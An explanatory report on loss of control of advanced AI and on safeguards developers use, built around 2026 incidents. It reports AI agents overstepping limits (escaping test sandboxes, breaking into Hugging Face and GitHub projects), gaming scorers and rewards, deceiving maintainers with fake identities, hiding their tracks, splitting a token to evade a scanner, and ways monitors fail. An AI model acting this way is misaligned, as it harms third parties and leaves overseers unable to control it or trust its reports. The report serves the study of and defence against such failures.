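# What AI developers should do to keep advanced AI under human control, and who is responsible for it

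## What losing control of AI means and who could prevent it

In AI safety research, loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. Many researchers, officials and AI companies think it could result from building ever more capable systems. They hold that safeguards, measures that prevent, detect or stop harmful action by an AI system, must be ready before such systems exist. Most of the duties under discussion would fall on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability so far reached.

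A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. A developer typically starts by adjusting them until the model predicts text well, then refines the model for particular kinds of work. Much of this refining is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automated scorer grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly graded behaviour more likely. An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or a command line, that can carry out a long series of steps without a person approving each one. A developer can run thousands of agents from one model at once.

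Developers train a model by grading its behaviour rather than writing rules for it, and the grades only approximate what they want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent passed it and went to the old spot. Models also learn shortcuts that earn high grades without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. Both are failures of alignment, which means that a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

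### The definition, and the finding of February 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* is a research review that governments launched at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The second condition excludes more events than the first. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts the definition because this condition limits the term to events on a catastrophic scale. The paper then bases its response plan on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

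Other definitions are wider. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, however hard it would be to regain control. The same event can therefore count as a loss of control under the EU code but not under the 2026 definition.

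Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for a loss of control. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a tendency to use them that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. The relevant capabilities include planning over long periods, deceiving people, recognising a test, evading monitoring and making working copies of itself. They define these capabilities by what a system observably does, without assuming anything about whether it is conscious.

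Based on the evidence available in February 2026, they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but they lost track of longer ones. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it, though these models typically failed in basic ways or the researchers caught them. The judgement that there was no immediate risk might not hold for long, because the length of task that agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Experts disagreed about where that would lead. Some thought human extinction was a plausible outcome, while others argued that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

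### Four situations that people confuse

An agent may exceed its instructions once, as when a programming agent deletes a file that its user told it to leave alone, and the user then notices and ends the session. The damage can be serious, but the user can stop the agent at any point.

The 2026 definition concerns a system that nobody can stop. Such a system would have to keep running while people tried to unplug it, for example by copying itself to computers its developer does not own. In February, models could not reliably complete key steps in this process, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. In one laboratory study, however, a model copied what researchers had told it were its own weights to new servers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades loss of control by level. At the highest level, corrective measures no longer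 work and few options for containment remain.

People may also hand decisions to AI gradually. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence over the main systems of society without any hostile AI or single leap in capability. A firm might give its purchasing to an AI system because the system is cheaper, and a ministry might do the same with its casework. Each step looks reasonable to those who take it. Tighter limits on what agents can reach would do little here, because people authorised every step. Kulveit and colleagues instead propose regulation, international coordination and research on how to strengthen human influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. Bengio and colleagues class this gradual process as "passive" loss of control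 and analyse only the "active" kind.

Misuse differs from loss of control because the system does what someone tells it to. Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* mentions the use of Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, in cyberattacks in late 2025. The attackers, allegedly a Chinese state-sponsored group, were in control of those attacks. The two categories can overlap, since a person could also instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control.

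Public statements often fail to distinguish between these meanings. In September 2026, Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026), using the phrase more loosely than the review he had chaired defined it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The main real example comes from July 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems when some of its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) alongside a longer technical report. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)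 the same day. Two METR staff members wrote it with one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified software weakness and retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which had no solution, contrary to the designers' intent. These 198 tasks made up about a fifth of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning.

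From 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them reached an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents running an unreleased research model were responsible for most of the activity, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol joined in.

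The two accounts differ slightly on the attack's purpose. OpenAI says the agents wanted to look up solutions online. METR's investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Most of the agents already had the correct flag, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer ran no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits the other evidence, but it is only slightly reassuring, because the agents' written reasoning shows that some of them recognised the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

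Several people at OpenAI saw parts of this early. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. An outage on 4 July led to a security investigation and repairs, but those leading the response did not realize that agents had been communicating. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents rebuilt the board the next day. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

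OpenAI received its decisive alert only on 19 July, after agents had moved on to its own research systems. It made the connection to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this happened when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

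This incident met the first part of the 2026 definition of loss of control, but not the second. For about eleven days, the agents did things that nobody had directed and that nobody in charge knew about. But regaining control was not close to "extremely costly or impossible". Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it began stopping the test runs, informed Hugging Face and quarantined the research model's weights. This took a large effort, and OpenAI also delayed some of its training. However, human intervention does not explain why the attack on Hugging Face died down. The attack ended after many agents' runs terminated on 12 July, and METR's investigators could not say why so many stopped at once.

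The incident changed the scientific assessment. The *International AI Safety Report* drew its evidence of such behaviour mostly from laboratories. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now coincided in a real system. The Panel uses a broader definition, under which loss of control begins when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns against treating that uncertainty as evidence that systems will stay controllable. Bengio also co-chairs the Panel, so its brief is not a fully independent check on the February judgement.

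Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel's argument for taking the July events more seriously than an ordinary fault. A system that errs from ignorance or at random makes fewer errors as it becomes more competent. But when a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's, more competence can make the problem worse.

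### The parties, and four senses of "responsible"

Developers can most directly prevent a loss of control, since they choose how to train a model, what it can access and when to stop a test. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures remain voluntary. Developers may also hire testing contractors to build test environments or probe their models, and an error in a contractor's set-up can let an agent escape the test environment.

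Independent researchers check developers' claims, usually with the developers' permission. METR took no payment for its inquiry at OpenAI, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. Its team spent six days on OpenAI's premises, within dates OpenAI set, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting such scrutiny affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their substantive claims.

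Governments can turn voluntary practices into law, and a few have begun to do so. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Courts decide who must compensate whom after harm has occurred. Insurers can act beforehand by refusing cover, or charging more for it, when a developer's precautions are poor.

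Asking which of these parties is responsible raises at least four questions, and their answers differ for the July incident. One question is who had a duty beforehand. OpenAI had a duty to contain its agents, and Hugging Face had a duty to secure its own servers.

Everything that contributed to the harm is one of its causes, including the agents' actions, OpenAI's decision to run the test with reduced safeguards, unsolvable tasks, previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and login credentials exposed on the public internet. A party can contribute to harm without having done anything wrong.

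Someone is to blame only if they should have acted differently, given what they knew or should have known. The 27 June alert matters more here than the software flaws, because staff had the relevant facts available and let the run continue. How much they are to blame depends on whether a careful team would have understood those facts at the time.

Law and contracts determine who has to pay for harm, and whoever pays may not be to blame. Under a negligence rule, the injured party must show fault, but under strict liability the developer pays for certain kinds of harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. An insurer may also have to pay despite having had no part in the events. The agents directly caused the break-in, but they have no money or legal standing, so a person or company has to pay.

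### The two questions that divide people

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what developers must do. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI set out two readings of what happened in July. On the default reading, OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practice and safeguards had fallen behind capabilities, so better isolation, monitoring and emergency response would help a great deal. On the graver reading, the cause is how developers now train agents, which can leave agents with goals that nobody gave them and make them willing to knowingly break safety rules and hide it. A stronger test environment would then give developers more time but wouldn't remove the cause. A developer might have to change how it trains models, or hold back the next one until it could show that the change had worked. OpenAI has promised work on both containment and training, and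 says that it will pace capabilities "when needed", though for now OpenAI decides when that is.

Bengio told Transformer in February that capabilities were advancing much faster than the means of managing their risks, and that this made them a matter for policymakers. In September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told governments that the companies admit to catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions and describe themselves as locked in a race. A defender of the companies can reply that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, told the victim and the public within two days of its alert, and opened its records to outsiders. Critics can counter that Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in three days before that alert.

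## The safeguards developers are asked to build

The two readings of the July incident call for different repairs, one to the test environment and the other to the training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, includes both. Under this plan, a developer first tries to train a model that does what people intend and then, as a second line of defence, builds the surrounding systems to limit the damage if the training has failed. The paper presents this as a research agenda with many unsolved problems, and it assumes that capabilities will not leap far ahead of what developers have already tested.

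The safeguards fall into six kinds: alignment training and checks on it, monitoring, containment, protection of model weights, limits on using a new model inside the company, and arrangements for stopping, recovering and reporting. Much of the evidence on how well they work comes from the companies themselves. The main outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

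### Training and checking for alignment

Alignment training addresses the cause of harmful behaviour, which is a model taking an action even though it has learned that its developer would object. The training relies on people recognising and rewarding good work, which becomes harder as models outperform them. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to help people grade, which they call amplified oversight. In one version, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge, who may then notice an error they would otherwise have missed. The developer trains the model on the resulting grades, looks for situations where it still behaves badly, and adds those to the training.

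Much of the everyday work is repairing faulty training environments. The fault can be in the task, the software in which the model attempts it or the scorer. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named faulty training environments as a likely contributor, particularly those in which a model can cheat or can succeed only by cheating.

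Anthropic tested this idea by training a model on 80 of its real environments in which models had cheated or could have. It then put the model into simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attacked simulated systems belonging to other organisations. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy an automated grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

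The experiment supports the more serious interpretation of the July incident, because it produced similar behaviour through training alone. It cannot show how much of the real behaviour came from training in faulty environments, since Anthropic deliberately concentrated those environments and does not think cheating is the only source of misalignment. But such faults are common. When Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

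After training a model, the developer has to check it. AISI ran such a check on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulated security test in which the model was permitted to target only some systems. AISI had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, filters that normally block hacking. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model had no access to the real internet and received a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task.

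AISI tested whether Astra would go beyond the permitted targets with a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

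Two features of the test make it hard to apply the 29.2% to real use. Astra may have noticed that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result, which AISI regards as the main limitation. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks.

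In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But a model may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work and worse on a difficult hacking task, so a developer needs to test both.

Checks of this kind mostly find failures that someone already knows to look for. In its later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic concedes that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking task that the model cannot solve within the permitted scope, to see what the model does instead. AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question. Improvements also may not last. Anthropic had Claude devise remedies for alignment failures but did not test whether the gains survived extensive further training on other tasks.

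### Monitoring of reasoning and actions

Monitoring is for cases where alignment training has failed but someone can still intervene. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads this reasoning along with the agent's commands and network traffic. No staff could read everything that thousands of agents produce, so Shah and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which a monitor that uses little compute reads all of it and passes the most suspicious parts to a more capable monitor that uses more.

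The response to a warning matters as much as the warning. Anthropic has built a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

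Judging each action separately is not enough for agents that work for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from the company's internal use of a model built for very long tasks. While working on a problem, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions. It tried to retrieve them, but a security scanner found a login token in its command and blocked it. The model then split the token in two, disguised both halves and rejoined them only when the program ran. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

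OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations where the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine if it hadn't timed out. The replay is weak evidence about unfamiliar behaviour, because OpenAI built the safeguards, graded the misses and chose situations it already knew about.

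Monitoring a model's reasoning also depends on that reasoning being informative. If a developer rewards a model for harmless-looking reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions while behaving as before. Anthropic tries to avoid this, yet found that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. Researchers who try to defeat monitors have sometimes succeeded, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers instructed it to. Developers may therefore have less to monitor as models improve. Shah and colleagues also warn that an AI monitor could itself be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees.

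### Containment and limited permissions

Containment limits the harm that a model's bad decisions can do. Shah and colleagues recommend treating a model as an untrusted insider, much as a bank treats an employee who might steal. The developer gives it only the access its task requires, records what it does and looks for anomalies. AI agents often have narrower jobs than employees, so their permissions can be narrower too. An agent that sorts invoices doesn't need to be able to send email or install software.

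AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows what can happen when one of these limits is missing. In late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing how well models can hack. AISI had given the agents access to the live internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the permitted networks and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

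Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. These figures do not give a reliable rate for either model, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files to real people, hoping they would run them. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same task, along with instructions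 for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says several attempts failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant.

The agents left AISI's sandbox by a route that AISI had opened for them, without breaching the sandbox itself. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities grew. Faulty instructions had also led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its limits, but others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

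Anthropic's incidents had a related cause. A test environment run by another organisation was misconfigured and had internet access. The models had been told that they were offline and may have explained away evidence that they were not. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes Anthropic's account of one case. In that account, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

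Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal the sandbox by default and to verify that it is sealed before every test. Before a series of runs, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision and confirm that the task has a solution. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, because such claims may be false.

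These rules would prevent a repeat of the known mistakes. They offer less protection against undiscovered flaws, like the one OpenAI's agents used to leave a sealed sandbox in July. An agent sealed off from the internet, files and accounts is easy to contain, but it can do little of the work people want from it. Every permission that lets it do more of that work also gives it something it could misuse.

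### Protection of model weights from theft

Whoever copies a model's weights can run the model on other computers without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to undo much of its alignment training. The developer cannot switch that copy off. The thief might be a foreign government, a criminal group or an employee. Shah and colleagues also consider a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers sabotage and manipulation of models as well as theft, since an attacker who can alter weights could change how a model behaves without stealing them.

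A basic step is to limit how many people can access a model's weights without someone else's approval. Researchers need to train and run the model but rarely need to handle the weights file itself. A developer can give them an interface for that work and concentrate its defences there. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that developers must add such measures to conventional ones, including physical security.

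In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder for a thief or a model to send out a large file. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

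Such defences increasingly have to withstand AI attackers as well as human ones. In a test that AISI published on 1 December, OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company with separate corporate, management and research networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain control of the research systems. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

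AISI had again switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team to monitor it or respond. One Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and an error in the router's settings let the models skip a stage of the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Still, a developer that relies on its network design alone to protect its weights should reconsider.

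Weight security does not affect what a model does while the developer or its partners are running it. Anthropic states that its internal security was not involved in the incidents it reported on 30 July, and nobody stole a model in any of that month's incidents. One developer's security also cannot protect the public if a rival's systems are insecure, because an attacker can target the rival instead.

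### Limits on a new model's use inside the company

A model can do harm before any customer has used it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists misuse by staff, theft and harmful action by the system itself among the risks that exist before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still an internal model. Rules that apply only from release would come too late for such a model.

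Developers can start with a small group of internal users, monitor them closely and widen access only if little goes wrong. OpenAI did this with its model for very long tasks. In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked outside access, but this one searched for about an hour until it found a vulnerability, then published its method.

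After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, because forgetting them had caused some of the failures. It then restored limited access with the new monitoring, and several weeks later had seen no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards. OpenAI presents this as a success for gradual deployment, and the small scale did make the problems easier to find and correct. But OpenAI discovered the weakness in its sandbox only because the model had already used it to reach the public internet.

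Internal limits also have to cover everyone who uses a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic is now building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its rules require.

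Such restrictions slow down the researchers working on the next model, who stand to gain most from using the new one. Some proposals would go further and require a waiting period before a developer could use a new model to help build the next.

### Stopping, recovery and incident reporting

Once other safeguards have failed, a developer needs to end the activity, undo what it can and tell those affected. In July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. However, the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. Being able to stop a system also helps only if the people in charge recognise that they should, which OpenAI's staff failed to do after the alert of 27 June.

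Developers can sometimes reverse training as well, because they save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, as it proceeds. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. This worked because the company noticed early. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it detected a tendency to reward hack only late in training, when going back would have meant discarding far more work.

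A pause in training gives a developer time to make repairs, but someone has to decide when the repairs are good enough for training to resume. In its account of Astra's release, OpenAI says it restarted a large training run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Anthropic kept some of its riskier training environments paused until people could review them by hand. In both cases, the company that wanted to resume also set the conditions for resuming.

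Effects outside the company are harder to reverse. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission that its model had made, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite the method. That was harmless, and even useful to the contest, but closing the submission would have achieved just as little if the model had published stolen passwords or working attack code.

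Incident reports let other organisations look for the same fault. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found the three incidents. Anthropic also built the simulations for its experiment on cheating using details OpenAI had published. AISI told GitHub what its agents had done, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

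Organisations can only report what they have detected. The letter from the Office of Rep. Casar notes that the earliest of Anthropic's incidents took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and according to the letter, nothing in the company's answers suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic has since changed its monitoring, so this criticism applies to the system it had in the spring.

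### How much several layers add

Each of these safeguards has gaps, so developers combine them in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a company has a monitor, a sandbox and a human reviewer, and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. Suppose their failures are also independent, meaning that an action that gets past one is no more likely to get past the others. Of 1,000 dangerous actions, 100 would get past the monitor, 10 of those would get out of the sandbox, and the reviewer would miss one, or 0.1% of the original 1,000.

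Now suppose that 5% of the time, a shared cause defeats all three layers at once. Of 100,000 dangerous actions, 5,000 would succeed for that reason alone. The layers would work normally against the other 95,000 and miss 0.1% of them, which is 95. In total, 5,095 would succeed, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the rate without the shared cause. As a formula:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ = 0.05095

A fourth layer that also misses 10%, and that the same cause can defeat, would prevent only about 86 of the 5,095. Halving the frequency of the shared cause would prevent almost 2,500. The percentages are invented, but the comparison shows why a developer should look for causes that can defeat several safeguards at once before adding another.

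In its July tests, AISI switched off the classifiers and opened the internet connection in the same runs, both because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It had no dedicated monitor watching the tests as they ran, and it had not thought it necessary to forbid deception. The remaining safeguards were the models' alignment training, general network monitoring and the caution of strangers on GitHub. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, so a single error there was enough to cause a failure.

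Safeguards can also fail together for reasons that are harder to see in advance. A monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches may have the same misaligned goal, and an agent that gains control of a developer's servers might be able to disable both the monitor and the sandbox. People can also share a mistaken assumption, such as that a model will not go beyond its task. For safeguards against misuse, Shah and colleagues advise developers to have one team build the defences and a separate team, or outsiders, try to break them, so that the testers are less likely to share the builders' mistaken assumptions.

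## The view that developers should set the limits themselves

One view is that developers should decide how many of these safeguards are enough, and how capable a model may become before its developer must have them. Developers know their systems best, since they can test a model months before anyone else sees it. They can also change a rule faster than a parliament can, and rivals and legislators can learn what works from their rules.

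OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 offer some support for this view. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared on 18 August, eleven days after the company said Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. By then OpenAI required new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. A legislature could hardly have written such a rule that quickly, or known how much computing power it would need. However, OpenAI tightened its rules only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it concedes that its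 earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

### The case for imperfect rules now

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to put certain safeguards in place before going further if a model proves to have a certain dangerous capability. For example, if a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, the developer will not release it without safeguards against that use. People who disagree about whether or when a capability will arrive can still agree on such a promise, because most of the burden arises only if the capability appears.

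The best-known defence of making these promises early is Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He starts with how older industries manage risk. Nuclear regulators quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor's core. Drug regulators ask for studies of a medicine's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. Nobody can yet do the same for advanced AI. To estimate the risk from biological weapons, an analyst would need to know which steps of weapons production a model helps with, whom it helps and by how much. The systems causing concern do not exist yet, so there are no accidents to count, and good answers may come only once the danger is present.

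Mature risk management could therefore take decades. Some people want to delay AI development until then, and others want to delay regulation, but Karnofsky finds neither realistic. He suggests that companies develop safety policies the way they develop new products, by releasing a basic version, finding its flaws and improving it. He accepts that such policies will be vague and poorly justified at first. Critics should therefore ask how often a company revises its policy, and whether it lists the open questions and eventually resolves them.

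The comparison with products holds only for mistakes that are found while they are still small. A company can fix a faulty app the following week, but if it sets a threshold too high and loses control of a model, it may not be able to correct the mistake. The July incident fits Karnofsky's argument fairly well, because the harm was limited and OpenAI changed its rules within weeks. The freedom to revise its rules also lets a company loosen one that has become inconvenient.

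Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that competition can spread good safety practices, through what he calls a "race to the top". A company that adopts such a practice may gain in reputation or find it easier to recruit. Rivals then copy the practice so as not to look worse. The first company loses its advantage, but the whole industry becomes safer without a new law.

There is some evidence of such copying. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing risks. But a report format is much easier to copy than a pause in training, which is expensive and may leave a company behind its competitors.

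### From threshold to decision

A developer's safety framework is a set of conditional promises. The developer picks a kind of harm and defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could contribute to that harm. It then tests new models, and if one reaches the threshold, the developer must add the safeguards listed for it. Someone then decides whether those safeguards are good enough to proceed. Google DeepMind built its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework this way, according to Karnofsky, and described it as exploratory.

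Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, at which a model could make existing dangers considerably worse, and a Critical threshold, at which it could create unprecedented dangers. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

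For self-improvement, OpenAI rates a model High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this if an agent outperformed human research scientists, or if gains as large as that from its o1 model to its o3 model took a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example), for several months running. OpenAI worries that new capabilities would then arrive faster than its oversight could adapt, and that people might lose control of the system.

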